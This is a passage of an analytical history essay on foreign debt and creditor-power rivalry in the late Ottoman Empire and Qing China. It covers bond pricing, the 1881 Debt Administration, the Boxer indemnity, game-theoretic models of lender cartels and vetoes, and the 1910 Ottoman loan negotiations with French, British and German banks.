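# Rivalry among creditor powers as room for maneuver for debtor states

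## Foreign loans and foreign control in the Ottoman Empire and China

Between the 1850s and the First World War, the Ottoman Empire and China under the Qing, its last dynasty, ran up large debts to foreigners. Both remained independent states with their own rulers, armies and diplomats. Their creditors lived mostly in Britain, France, Germany and Russia, whose governments took a growing interest in whether the debts were repaid. These countries were creditor powers, meaning states whose banks and investors lend to a foreign government and whose diplomats back their claims. They were also rivals for trade and territory, and eventually in war, and Ottoman and Chinese officials looked for ways to benefit from this rivalry. How much they could hope to gain depended on how the loans worked and who backed them.

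### How a government loan worked

Governments borrowed abroad by selling bonds. Each bond had a face value, say £100, which the government promised to repay, and it paid a fixed percentage of that value in interest each year. Investors who doubted the promise paid less than face value, and the price they paid, called the issue price, largely determined the loan's real cost. Birdal's *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* (2010) gives an extreme case from 1874, when the Ottoman government sold £40 million of 5 percent bonds at an average of 43.5 percent of face value. An investor paid £43.50 for a £100 bond and received £5 a year, a yield of about 11.5 percent. The government took on £40 million of debt and received about £17.4 million, before the bankers' charges.

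No other Ottoman loan of those years cost as much, but the rest were hardly cheap. Ecchia (2010), in *The economic policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)*, cites an estimate that between 1854 and 1874 the government borrowed 242 million Ottoman liras on paper and received about 128 million. (A lira was worth a little less than a pound.)

Lenders had reason to doubt the Ottoman treasury, which drew up its first budget only in the early 1860s, and even then nobody checked its estimates against results. So the government backed many of its loans with a pledged revenue, a tax or customs income set aside to pay a particular debt. The first foreign loan, raised in 1854 to pay for the Crimean War against Russia, was backed by the best security the empire could offer, the yearly tribute from Egypt, which Egypt's ruler paid straight into the Bank of England. That loan cost an effective 7.9 percent,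 while the Galata bankers, the Istanbul financiers who had lent to the state until then, were charging over 15. A year later Britain and France, the empire's allies in the war, guaranteed another loan, and investors paid slightly more than face value for bonds that carried only 4 percent interest. As good security ran short, the government backed later loans with the sheep tax, the copper mines and various tithes, and ministers pledged some revenues several times over.

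There were three groups on the lending side, with different interests. The bondholders had put up the money and bore the loss if payments stopped. Some were rich, but Birdal reproduces a letter from an officer's widow with four children whose money was all in the bonds of 1854. The banks arranged the bond issues and sold them to the public. They earned a commission, the difference between what they paid the government for the bonds and what they charged investors, or both, so a bank could profit from a loan that later defaulted.

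Foreign ministries usually did not lend money themselves, but they could help or hinder loans. In 1860 the French government refused to let an Ottoman loan be quoted on the Paris stock exchange, and the loan failed. British ministers preferred to stay out of such matters. When holders of Ottoman bonds asked for help in 1875, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Derby, told them that by "invariable rule" the foreign investments of British subjects did not merit government protection (Stolz 2021, *Impossible to provide an accurate estimate*), but the rule lasted less than three years.

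### The Ottoman default and the settlement of 1881

By 1875 debt payments took more than half of Ottoman revenue. Harvests had failed in several provinces, and an insurrection in the Balkans was costing the state a lot of money. In October the grand vizier announced that the state would pay only half the interest due, and the following April it stopped paying on all its debt except the loan that Britain and France had guaranteed.

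Nobody could say for certain how much Ottoman debt was in default. A lawyer from the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, founded in 1868 to press the claims of British lenders, told investors in London that the debt was £214.5 million. Birdal puts it at £252.8 million on the eve of the settlement, about eleven times the treasury's yearly revenue. Stolz found that leading bondholders worked with accountants and statisticians to find an accurate way to measure the debt, but concluded that there was none because every method favored some class of investor over another.

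Disagreements among investors gave the Ottoman government several years' grace. Those whose bonds were secured by the Egyptian tribute wanted a separate deal and got one in 1877. They accepted less interest, which freed about £280,000 a year of the tribute. The government, bankrupt and at war with Russia, used that sum to back 5 million liras of new bonds sold in London and Paris. The local Galata bankers also lent it money, and in 1879 they took over the collection of six taxes, some of which the government had already pledged to foreign bondholders. Birdal thinks that if the foreign investors had stayed united in 1877, they could have forced terms on a government desperate for cash. Divisions among its creditors helped the empire through the war, but borrowing was still expensive. The new bonds sold at 52 percent of face value, and the local bankers charged up to 24 percent interest.

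Defeat by Russia in 1878 weakened the Porte's bargaining position. At the Congress of Berlin, the European powers revised the peace terms and recommended that an international commission appointed by governments supervise Ottoman finances. To avoid this, the Porte invited the bondholders' representatives to Istanbul, and in December 1881 it issued the Decree of Muharrem. According to Ecchia, the decree cut the nominal debt by almost half, while Birdal's totals, £252.8 million before and £106.4 million after, imply a cut of 58 percent. The two probably count slightly different loans and arrears.

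In return, until it had paid off the debt, the Porte handed over the revenue from salt, tobacco, stamps, spirits and fish, the silk tithe of certain districts and several provincial tributes. A new body, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, collected this money and paid it to the bondholders. It hired and dismissed its own staff, most of them Ottoman subjects. A government commissioner could attend its meetings and inspect its accounts but not interfere.

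The council of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration had seven members. One represented both British and Dutch bondholders, and France, Germany, Austria, Italy and the Ottoman side had one each. Ecchia assigns the last seat to a delegate of the Imperial Ottoman Bank, an Anglo-French institution that also served as the empire's state bank, while Birdal counts it as a second French seat. Bondholders' organizations or banks chose most of the foreign members. This mattered to the Ottoman government because a commission like the one proposed at the Congress of Berlin would have answered to foreign governments first.

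The administration grew as the Ottoman government pledged more revenue for new loans. By 1914 it controlled about a third of state revenue, according to the usual estimate, which Birdal and Ecchia both repeat. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives a higher figure for June of that year, about 14 million liras out of an expected 28.2 million, or about half. Part of the difference may be money that the administration collected for the government, in addition to what it took for the old debt.

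Şen's *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)* argues that the administration came out of hard bargaining among bondholders, foreign governments and Ottoman officials, and that it worked as a semi-autonomous part of the Ottoman state. Nationalist historians have treated it as a tool of European imperialism. The borrowing record gives Şen's view some support. Between 1881 and 1914, according to an estimate Ecchia cites, the government received 89 percent of the face value of its loans, compared with little more than half before the default. Lenders charged less because they trusted the council to pay them, but they trusted it because the Porte could no longer easily refuse to pay, or settle with one class of bondholder at the expense of the rest, as it had in 1877.

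### China's customs and the Boxer indemnity

China began borrowing heavily abroad after Japan defeated it in 1895 and demanded an indemnity. The Qing government financed the indemnity with three large loans from rival groups of European banks. As security, it pledged the income of the Maritime Customs, the Chinese agency that taxed seaborne trade under a British inspector-general, Robert Hart. Like the Egyptian tribute, customs revenue suited foreign lenders because it came in steadily and outsiders could monitor it.

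In 1900 the Boxers, a violent movement against foreigners, won the support of the Qing court, and foreign armies occupied Beijing. The peace terms of 1901, the Boxer Protocol, obliged China to pay eleven powers 450 million taels, a unit of silver that the Protocol valued at three British shillings, for a total of £67.5 million. Fitzpatrick (2024), in *Globalization or Empire*, notes that this was double what Hart had expected. Interest at 4 percent over 39 years brought the total to 982 million taels. Chang and Kao (2023), in *Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925*, explain that banks had advanced the money for the payment to Japan, but this amount was too large for any bank to advance, so China owed the instalments directly to the powers. The Boxer debt therefore brought in no cash, whereas Ottoman loans had brought in some even on bad terms.

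The Protocol also defined the indemnity as a debt in gold, but China collected its taxes in silver. When silver lost value, China kept paying in taels at the old rate until the powers, led by the United States, demanded 8 million taels more to cover their losses. Chang and Kao think China had a legal case for refusing, since the schedule annexed to the Protocol stated the yearly payments in taels. Prince Qing, the chief Qing negotiator, did not press it. He borrowed the money from HSBC, a British bank, and had paid all the powers by 1906. Chang and Kao call this a diplomacy of appeasement and credit it with a quarter-century of peaceful relations with the Western powers. But by an estimate that Fitzpatrick cites, repayments to foreigners consumed more than half of what the Qing demanded from the provinces and the customs.

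### Tariffs fixed by treaty

Neither the Ottoman Empire nor China could freely raise customs duties when it was short of money. The Ottomans were bound by the capitulations, treaty privileges that exempted foreigners from many local laws and taxes. Sultans had first granted them voluntarily to attract trade, but by the nineteenth century the powers treated them as rights. Apart from taxes on real estate, foreign residents paid direct taxes only if their own governments agreed. Commercial treaties fixed the tariff. An Anglo-Ottoman agreement of 1838 set the import duty at 5 percent and let foreign merchants move goods inside the empire for 3 percent, while local merchants still paid 8. The import duty rose to 8 percent in 1861, 11 percent in 1907 and 15 percent in 1914, each time with the powers' consent. The capitulations lasted until the Ottoman government abolished them during the First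 World War. China's treaties similarly held its import tariff to 5 percent, though it yielded less in practice, and China did not regain the right to set its own rates until 1930.

The bondholders did not always defend the treaties that limited Ottoman customs duties, because they were paid from Ottoman revenue. The Debt Administration supported the Porte's requests for higher duties against the wishes of European merchants. Adam Block, who represented British bondholders on its council, complained that the treaties deprived the state of legitimate means of paying for reform.

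Historians call this sort of position informal empire, in which a foreign power shapes the finances, trade and policy of a country that it neither annexes nor governs. John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson gave the idea its classic form in a 1953 article on British free trade, and older accounts of the Ottoman debt built on it. Historians still disagree about how well it fits. Fitzpatrick argues that the banks in China worked closely with their foreign ministries to limit Chinese sovereignty. Ghassan Moazzin, one of the historians Fitzpatrick answers, argues that the banks mainly wanted a stable and creditworthy customer and that Chinese financiers helped shape the terms. Lord Derby's refusal and Block's complaint show that interests within a creditor power did not always align. China had little influence, though, over the indemnity and the tariff.

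### Who held the debt

By 1911 no single country held half of the Qing government's debt. The Ottoman debt was more concentrated, but its division among creditor countries is harder to establish. The British Admiralty's *A handbook of Turkey in Europe* (1917), a wartime intelligence publication, attributes 62 percent of it to France and 29 percent to Germany. Pamuk's *The Ottoman Economy in World War I* (2005) gives less precise figures.

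| Creditor country | Chinese debt, 1911 (Fitzpatrick) | Ottoman debt, 1914 (Admiralty) | Ottoman debt, 1914 (Pamuk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 41% | not given | under 15% |
| France | 14% | 62% | more than half |
| Germany | 22% | 29% | more than 20% |
| Russia | 7.5% | not given | not given |
| Belgium | 6.5% | not given | not given |
| United States | 3% | not given | not given |

The handbook's percentages fall within Pamuk's limits, and its total of 151.7 million liras is nearly the same sum as his £140 million. But the handbook's total includes a loan of 22 million liras that was only projected in April 1914, and its percentages leave just 9 percent for Britain and all other creditors. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that French investors held well over half of the debt and German investors a fifth to three-tenths. The change since the default is clearer. British and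 French investors together held around 70 percent of the debt at that time, but by 1914 Britain had become a minor creditor and Germany the second largest.

An older account of Constantinople before the default, which Birdal quotes, suggests that a state was better off owing money to several powers than to one, because the demands of several embassies tended to cancel out and leave the supposedly weak government free to act. Birdal adds that a power that seized a debtor's assets on its own could expect protests from others with claims on the same assets. Egypt loosely fits this view. Two governments, the British and the French, appointed the agents who ran its debt from 1876, and six years later Britain occupied the country, though Egypt differed in many other ways. However, the Ottoman bondholders of 1881 ended up on one council, and the eleven Boxer powers presented China with a single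 bill. Having several creditors might therefore give a debtor a choice of lenders or leave it facing several governments defending the same claim, and the question is what determined which of these happened.

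## When rivalry between the strong helps the weak

A second lender can save a government money by competing for the loan. For example, a government wants to borrow £10 million and would pay up to 8 percent a year. Making the loan would cost lender A 4 percent a year, including the risk of default, and lender B 4.5 percent. If A is the only lender, it charges 8 percent, or £800,000 a year. If B also bids, they undercut each other until the rate reaches 4.5 percent and B drops out. A then lends at just under 4.5 percent, and the government pays about £450,000 a year.

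B's costs determine the rate, even though B lends nothing. B's offer is the government's outside option, the best deal it can get elsewhere if its talks with A fail. When A was the only lender, the outside option was to go without the loan, which was no better than paying 8 percent. Leverage from rivalry is the improvement in terms that a weaker party gets because it can credibly take its business to a competitor. Here it is worth 3.5 percentage points, or £350,000 a year. If A and B agree to quote 8 percent and split the loan, the government loses this leverage even though it still has two lenders.

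Creditor powers often wanted political influence as well as interest. Suppose each lender's government values that influence at one percentage point of interest, or £100,000 a year, and compensates its bank for lending at a lower rate. A can now afford to lend at 3 percent and B at 3.5, so competition brings the rate down to about 3.5. In return, the borrower grants privileges, perhaps a railway concession or a post for a foreign adviser. It saves £100,000 a year in interest but may lose more than that through the privileges. It can refuse to grant them only if some lender still offers a loan at 4.5 percent without political conditions.

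### Leverage, protection and delay

Rivalry can also help a weak state that has no leverage. Suppose the governments of A and B would each like to seize the borrower's customs house, and each would fight to stop the other from doing so. The borrower keeps its customs house because each power deters the other. The borrower gets this protection without doing anything, but the protection doesn't affect the interest rate, so a protected state with a single lender still pays 8 percent.

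Rival creditor powers sometimes leave a debtor state alone only because they have not yet agreed how to divide it. This looks like protection, but it ends once they agree, for example, that one will take the northern ports and the other the southern ones. Rivalry protects the debtor only when there is no division that both powers would prefer to leaving it alone. Officials in weak states had to guess which situation they were in, since a rival's silence could mean either.

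Powers can also divide a country without annexing any of it. If A agrees to lend only for railways in the north and B only for those in the south, each has a sphere of influence, a region where it claims the first right to concessions. Each is then the only lender in its region and can charge 8 percent there.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel called the third party who gains from a quarrel the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices". In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), he distinguished rivals who paralyze each other from rivals who compete for the third party's favor. The third party can set conditions only when the rivals compete for its favor. Simmel's main example was the buying public in a competitive market. Buyers hardly depend on any one seller, but they depend completely on sellers as a group, so a coalition of sellers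 "would at once reverse the relationship".

Simmel also thought the reason for the rivals' hostility mattered. If A and B are hostile only because both want to make this loan, their quarrel ends when the borrower chooses one of them, and so does the borrower's leverage. If they were already enemies, the choice may start a fight in which the borrower has taken a side.

*Soziologie der Konkurrenz* (Simmel and Helle, 2008), which presents a 1903 essay in English, describes competition as a struggle that rivals fight through their own performance, to the advantage of a third person. Performance matters because a borrower benefits when a bank wins by quoting a lower rate, but not when it wins because its government keeps the rival's bonds off the stock exchange.

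### Power as the reverse of dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) stated the general principle more compactly in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. In his theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for any drawbacks of doing so. One of his examples is a home builder who needs capital and may or may not find it at another loan agency.

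Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relationship can move back toward balance, and a debtor state could try all of them. It can want less from the lender by cutting its borrowing. It can find other lenders. It can make the lender value the relationship more, which Emerson called giving status, but a railway concession would also work. Or it can join with other borrowers so that the lender has no one else to lend to.

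Lenders can join together too. Emerson distinguished a network, in which two parties are separate alternatives for a third, from a coalition, in which they deal with the third as one. A borrower pays 4.5 percent when A and B are in a network and 8 percent when they form a coalition, although there are two lenders in both cases.

### When a lenders' cartel holds

Banks A and B would both earn more by quoting 8 percent and sharing the business than by competing, but each would earn still more, for a while, by quoting 7.9 percent and taking all of it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out when the gain from sharing outweighs the gain from undercutting. The report is about companies that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, but the same arithmetic applies to banks that have signed one, if no court or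 government enforces it.

Suppose that n lenders each have costs of 4 percent and that the government takes out a new one-year loan of £10 million every year. If the lenders agree to charge 8 percent, they make a combined profit of £400,000 a year, or £400,000/n each. A lender that cheats by charging slightly less makes almost the whole £400,000 once. The others then stop cooperating, the rate falls to 4 percent, and no lender makes a profit afterward.

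Let δ be the value that a lender puts today on £1 of next year's profit. Sticking to the cartel is worth

(£400,000/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = £400,000 / (n(1 − δ)).

This is at least as much as the £400,000 from cheating if n(1 − δ) is no more than 1, which means that

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two lenders can sustain a cartel if each values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. That threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 with three lenders and to 0.83 with six, the number of national banking groups in the China Consortium by 1912. Each extra member makes cheating more tempting, because a lender with a smaller share has more to gain from taking all the business and less to lose if the cartel collapses.

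These thresholds are fairly easy to meet. A lender that can earn 5 percent elsewhere has a δ of about 0.95, so about twenty equal lenders could keep an annual cartel going. Having many lenders may therefore not be enough to protect a borrower. But the condition shows only that a cartel can last once it exists. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers little guidance on whether a particular group of companies will form one. The table gives their results for several departures from the simple case.

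| Situation | Weight each lender must put on next period's profit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n equal lenders | 1 − 1/n | 0.83 for six |
| n equal lenders, with a loan only every T periods | (1 − 1/n)^(1/T) | 0.96 for six, if T = 4 |
| Two lenders, with a chance µ each period that an outsider lends at cost | 1/(2 − µ) | 0.67 if µ = 0.5 |
| Two lenders, with a share s for the smaller one | 1 − s | 0.9 if s = 0.1 |
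| Two lenders, with a chance ρ each period that a far better newcomer displaces both | 1/(2(1 − ρ)) | 0.63 if ρ = 0.2 |

A cartel of lenders is harder to sustain when loans are large and rare, because a lender gains more by undercutting the others and they cannot retaliate until the next loan. The US government has used the same approach against vaccine makers by buying in bulk. If lenders value next year's profit at 95% of this year's (δ = 0.95), a cartel of six equal lenders survives when the government borrows every three years but not when it borrows every four. A cartel of two survives gaps of up to thirteen years. But a treasury short of cash can rarely put off borrowing for four years.

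Outside lenders weaken a cartel even in years when they don't appear. If one is likely to appear soon and spoil the profits anyway, a member has less to lose by cheating now. A 50% chance of an outsider each year weakens a cartel of two lenders as much as adding a permanent third lender would.

A cartel member with a small share is easily tempted to cheat, and so is one with low costs, which has less to fear from a price war. In the original example, A would still earn half a point a year after the cartel collapsed, because B cannot go below 4.5 percent. If they split the business equally, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.57. Giving A a larger share would help, but it would make B more inclined to cheat. Secrecy also weakens the cartel, because a promised mine or an extra commission is harder to check than a published interest rate.

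Government enforcement can make a cartel much easier to sustain. Suppose six lenders share the £400,000 annual profit, and a government can cost any cheat half that sum by closing the stock exchange to its bonds. The weight that members must place on future profits for the cartel to hold falls from 0.83 to 0.67. A penalty of five-sixths of the year's profit would hold the cartel together even if its members cared nothing about the future. Governments can also settle disputes by trading a concession in one country for one in another, which banks could hardly do without an explicit agreement.

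However, the same governments also want influence, and a foreign ministry that can discipline its banks can also order them to break ranks with other lenders. If being the sole lender is worth an extra £100,000 a year to a bank's government, the payoff from cheating rises from £400,000 to £500,000. Two equal lenders must then put a weight of at least 0.6 on future profits, instead of 0.5, to keep cooperating.

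### When the debtor needs everyone's consent

So far, the borrower has needed only one lender to agree. But the Ottoman government could raise its import duty only if all the treaty powers agreed. Each could therefore veto an increase, and when every power has a veto, an additional power is another party that can demand something in return for its consent.

Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, worked out the price of permission using a parking lot that drivers can enter only with a green permit from one person and a red permit from another. The same mathematics applies to a government with a long list of measures that need foreign consent. Suppose the values of these measures to the government are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If consent costs P per measure, the government goes ahead with those worth more than P, a fraction 1 − P of the list.

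A single power with the only veto sets P to make P(1 − P) as large as possible. The answer is 1/2, and half the measures go ahead. Now let n powers each set a separate price. If the others charge S in total, a power that charges p earns p(1 − p − S), and its best choice is p = (1 − S)/2. When all n powers do the same, S is (n − 1)p, so each charges 1/(n + 1) and the total price is

P = n/(n + 1).

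Two powers together charge 2/3. Six charge 6/7, or about 0.86, and only one measure in seven goes ahead.

The powers lose as well. A single power would have earned 0.25 from each measure, while the six together earn about 0.12. *Fragmentation in Property* attributes this kind of waste to owners not bearing the full cost that their refusals impose on one another. If the six powers agreed on a joint price, they would charge 1/2 in total, and both they and the debtor would gain. A pact among the powers can therefore help a debtor that needs their permission, even though such a pact ruins the same debtor when it seeks a loan.

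Buchanan and Yoon warn that some people who hold a veto do not want payment and will refuse any offer. The model also leaves out how vetoes can help the weak. When the powers need one another's consent to carve up a country, that country benefits because each power demands a lot in return for agreeing. Vetoes can protect a state from its creditors but also prevent it from reforming its taxes.

Many relationships fall between the case where any one power is enough and the case where the country needs them all. In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model two dominant powers that each threaten to cut off supplies to a country that buys from both. Leaving aside their demands about where the country buys, it keeps the sum of what it could earn with each power alone, minus what it earns with both. Suppose it could earn 8 with only the first power, 7 with only the second, and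 10 with both. The first can then demand 3 and the second 2, which is what the country would lose if each cut it off, and the country keeps 5. If the supplies are less interchangeable, so that it could earn only 6 with the first alone or 5 with the second alone, but still 10 with both, it keeps 1.

In the model, powers whose products are close substitutes also try to contain each other. Each presses the country to buy less from its rival, and these opposing demands partly cancel out. Clayton and colleagues find that the country may do worse when the powers accommodate each other. But a power can also contain its rival by restricting what it sells to it, such as advanced computer chips. This makes the rival's products more expensive and the country's alternative worse. How much a third country gains from hostility therefore depends on whether the powers spend their money winning it over or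 damaging each other.

### What leverage requires

A weak state's leverage depends on six conditions: the rival powers are capable, the weak state can switch between them, they have no pact with each other, it has something to offer them, it can refuse them, and none of them can simply take what it wants. Each condition is a matter of degree, and there is a serious objection to relying on any of them.

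How much the rival must be able to offer is debatable. The IMF, which lends to governments in financial crises, published an article (2026) that argues even a modest alternative greatly reduces a dominant power's leverage. A power that controls 95 percent of an essential input can dictate terms, but at 85 percent its leverage is already falling quickly. That is plausible for a country trying to survive after a supplier cuts it off, but it applies less well to a large loan. If B can lend only £1.5 million of the £10 million, A earns £340,000 a year by charging 8 percent on the rest, and about £50,000 by matching B on the whole sum. A will therefore not match B, and most of the debt will stay expensive.

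In 1910 the Ottoman government turned from French banks to German ones, but a debtor may not be free to switch even when another lender has money, because a lender's government may control much else that the debtor needs. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) attributes a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. Suppose that borrowing from lender B would lead lender A's government to close its ports to the debtor's exports, at a cost equal to two percentage points of interest. B's 4.5 percent loan would then effectively cost the debtor 6.5 percent, and A could charge nearly that much. Another model by the same three economists includes countries that can use only one power's supplies. These countries have an outside option of zero, however many powers compete elsewhere.

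Every member of a creditor pact has a reason to cheat, and many pacts break down. But a cartel that makes frequent loans at visible prices, with governments behind it, could easily outlast a debtor government that has salaries to pay next month.

When two rivals are nearly equal, a weaker third party doesn't need much to offer, because a small addition to either side can settle the contest. Simmel pointed to small parliamentary parties that decide votes between two large ones. But debtor states usually offer things they can sell only once. Ministers see the lower interest rate in this year's budget, while their successors bear most of the burden of a railway concession or a foreign-run tax office.

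If A and B really compete, the rate is 4.5 percent whether the government's limit is 8 percent or 20. The ability to refuse matters when competition fails, because a cartel charges whatever the borrower can bear. The Galata bankers charged the Ottoman government up to 24 percent when it was bankrupt and at war. Simmel, in *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II* (1896), described a small state that depends completely on two powerful neighbors. In a conflict, each holds it responsible for what the other forced it to do, so rivalry makes its position worse. Once it has some freedom of action, the same rivalry can work in its favor. His medieval example was the vassal, who had security against each of his lords because he could hold land from several, while an unfree man had only one master.

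This bargaining assumes that A cannot send troops. In the example, A earns £400,000 a year as the only lender and about £50,000 when B competes. Suppose A could instead occupy the customs house and clear £150,000 a year after paying the garrison, but would then lose the loan business. A would gain from seizing the customs house only when B competes. A debtor that successfully plays its lenders off against each other may therefore make force more attractive. The usual reply is that occupation is expensive and that other powers will resist it. That is often true, but the debtor's low interest rate then depends on B's government being willing to fight over another country's customs house.

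## Choosing between lenders: the Ottoman loan of 1910 and today's competing lenders

A debtor can switch lenders only if another lender has the money and its government's permission to lend. Before the First World War, Paris had the largest market for government bonds and the lowest interest rates in the world. A decree of 1823 let the Paris stock exchange list a foreign state's bonds only if the French finance and foreign ministers approved, and later rules kept a ministerial veto. A government could still sell unlisted bonds in France, but its credit suffered. *French Foreign Policy and Financial Institutions* (Sefer 2024) gives examples of how France used this power. In 1908, France threatened to keep Argentina's next loan off the exchange after Argentina chose to buy artillery from the German firm Krupp instead of the French firm Schneider.

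The Ottoman government faced the same veto in 1903 and 1910. The veto did it little harm in 1903, when it wanted to replace old bonds, but much more in 1910, when the treasury needed new money.

### The debt consolidation of 1903

A decree of September 1903 merged the three remaining series of bonds from the 1881 settlement. The bondholders accepted a cut in face value from about 78 million liras to just under 30 million, by Sefer's figures, in return for a rise in their interest rate from 1 to 4 percent. The state gained 75 percent of the yearly surplus of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, the bondholders' council that collected the pledged taxes. This share was worth about 250,000 liras in 1904–5 and 1.67 million in 1913–14.

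The Ottoman government had hired a French financier, Maurice Rouvier, to draft the plan because French investors held the largest share of the bonds and he could win them over. When Rouvier became France's finance minister in 1902, a group of French banks took over the negotiations. But the Ottoman state could use the surplus to support the German-led Baghdad Railway, which was to run from Konya in Anatolia to Baghdad and the Persian Gulf. The railway's investors wanted the state to guarantee them a fixed sum for every kilometer, and the surplus could pay for that guarantee. The French banks were in effect freeing up money for their German rivals.

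The French ambassador in Istanbul, Constans, thought France should demand in return an equal place for the French group in the railway company, along with favors for French railway and dock companies elsewhere in the empire. The foreign minister, Delcassé, asked for 45 percent of the railway's capital for the French, 45 percent for the Germans and 10 percent for others, with the board split equally. He proposed to keep the new Ottoman bonds off the Paris exchange until France got what it wanted.

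Rouvier objected that this would punish the wrong people. Refusing to list new bonds in Paris hurts a government that wants to borrow there, but these bonds would replace ones that had traded on the exchange for more than twenty years and that French investors already owned. If the exchange refused the replacements, those investors' holdings would fall in value and the Sultan would lose little. Rouvier advised using the threat when the Ottomans next sought a loan. The ambassador also heard that Rouvier would leave the government rather than see the bonds refused, and the foreign ministry gave way. Rouvier's critics accused him of serving German interests, and his private bank did have German connections, but his argument about who would lose was sound.

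The railway's own bonds were new, and Delcassé succeeded in keeping them off the Paris exchange. In October 1903 the Germans offered the French group 30 percent of the company, with another 10 percent for the Izmir–Kasaba railway. Delcassé took the offer to a cabinet meeting that Rouvier did not attend, and the ministers rejected it because a German would chair the company. Deutsche Bank, which led the German group, then agreed to take 40 percent and give 30 percent to the Ottoman Bank, which had French shareholders. Investors in Berlin bought 50 million francs' worth of the bonds, and the first stretch of line opened a year later.

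The Ottoman government got its new settlement, its surplus and its railway. A quarrel inside the French government was largely responsible for the settlement, since Delcassé and the French bondholders wanted different things. The railway was possible because a second market could absorb the bonds. But 50 million francs was only about 2.2 million liras, and in 1910 the Ottoman government needed about five times as much.

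### Cavid Bey looks for a loan

The Young Turks, who had forced the Sultan to restore the constitution in 1908, wanted to modernize the state and the army quickly. The budget deficit rose from about 5.5 million liras to 9.7 million in a year. In May 1910 the finance minister, Cavid Bey, began looking for a loan of 10 to 11 million. Karabulut and Bayrakdar (2017), in *İkinci Meşrutiyet Döneminde İstikraz Politikası Üzerine Bir Basın Tartışması*, reconstruct what followed, mainly from Ottoman and British newspapers.

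Cavid had some reason to think he could choose his lender. In 1909 the British financier Ernest Cassel had led the founding of the National Bank of Turkey, which, according to *A Banker in the Ottoman Empire*, fitted Britain's strategy of offsetting French and German financial influence. That year the Ottoman government borrowed 7 million liras from the French-dominated Ottoman Bank. Hüseyin Cahid, who edited the pro-government newspaper *Tanin*, later wrote that the Ottoman Bank, fearing it would lose the business to Cassel, had offered terms that London could not match. If so, Cassel's bid improved the terms of a loan he did not make. But Hüseyin Cahid sat on the National Bank's board, and the foreign press gave a different account, in which Cassel had undertaken to provide £2 million of the loan and most of it had to come from Paris.

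In the summer of 1910, Cavid went to Paris and first approached the Ottoman Bank. The bank and Laurent, a French adviser to the Ottoman treasury, had drawn up a plan under which the bank's branches would receive the state's revenue and make all its local payments. The bank would not have to pay out more than the budget allowed. Cavid rejected this plan and the bank's second proposal, a guarantee from the Debt Administration. On August 8 he signed a contract for a loan of 11 million liras at 4 percent with a different French group, led by Crédit Mobilier. Istanbul's customs revenue secured the loan, and the contract gave the lenders no control over Ottoman accounts.

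Competition between two French banks had given Cavid the terms he wanted, but he had not consulted the French government, which now refused to list the bonds. Bertie (1910), the British ambassador in Paris, reported in a dispatch from the file *Baghdad Railway* that a French official named Louis had told him French investors had about £100 million at stake in Turkey, so the French government had a duty to check how the Ottomans spent new loans. Louis denied wanting French control and said that Turkish control would be enough if it worked. He also accused Cavid of hiding past spending. French newspapers gave other reasons, complaining that the Ottomans would spend French money on German weapons and fearing that Turkey was moving toward Germany's alliance.

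Bertie's dispatch also shows how weak the Ottoman position was. Louis expected the Turks to need another loan soon, and wondered whether to grant this one without political conditions and introduce them with the next one. A state that borrows every year therefore has to consider the conditions its lender may attach to later loans.

Cassel provisionally offered £6 million that year and £4 to £5 million the next if Crédit Mobilier had not secured a listing by October 1. French newspapers called this blackmail. The British Foreign Office had already suggested to the French in June that if France refused a listing until it got satisfaction over the Baghdad Railway, Britain would discourage lenders in London too. In late September the Foreign Office published a statement that Cassel had signed nothing and had advised the Turks to come to terms with France. On October 4, a senior official, Nicolson,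 told Cassel and the National Bank's head, Babington Smith, that the understanding with France was a basic principle of British policy.

Babington Smith protested that the Foreign Office had encouraged the bank at the start and was now forcing it out of the business it existed to do. He warned that the Turks would see British policy as an extension of French policy, and suggested that it might be better to close the bank. The Foreign Office answered that the Young Turks had become spendthrifts who worked against British interests.

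It isn't clear that Cassel could have raised the money anyway. British investors had little interest in Ottoman bonds, and Deutsche Bank turned him down when he looked for partners in Berlin. But Britain's withdrawal ended the bid before it could be tested. Cavid could nominally choose between lenders in three countries, but the British and French governments were acting together on this loan, the change from network to coalition that Emerson described.

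The French government then set its final terms. A French adviser would examine the documents of the Court of Accounts, the Ottoman audit office, and supervise its work. Another Frenchman would run the department of public accounts. French firms would receive at least as many orders from the loan as firms in other countries. A writer in the Paris newspaper *Le Temps* was confident that Turkey would come back to France, since London didn't want to lend and Berlin couldn't.

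The Ottoman cabinet rejected the terms, and the talks collapsed around October 24. According to a Berlin cable in the Taranaki Herald's *The Turkish Loan* (1910), a German syndicate was already prepared to advance the money in instalments of a million. The Kaiser had ordered the loan to go ahead without conditions, to keep Turkey from falling permanently under British and French domination. Karl Helfferich of Deutsche Bank reached an agreement with Cavid in less than two weeks.

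### What the German loan cost

The German group took 7.04 million liras of 4 percent bonds at 84 percent of face value, with an option for another 3.96 million. After paying the expenses of the issue, the Ottoman government received about 82 percent. The Spectator (1910) put Crédit Mobilier's reported offer at 86 percent after expenses. The table compares the two prices for the same quantity of bonds.

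| | German loan | Crédit Mobilier's price |
|---|---|---|
| Face value (liras) | 7,040,000 | 7,040,000 |
| Net price (% of face value) | 82 | 86 |
| Cash received (liras) | 5,773,000 | 6,054,000 |
| Yearly interest (liras) | 281,600 | 281,600 |
| Interest as a share of cash received | 4.88% | 4.65% |

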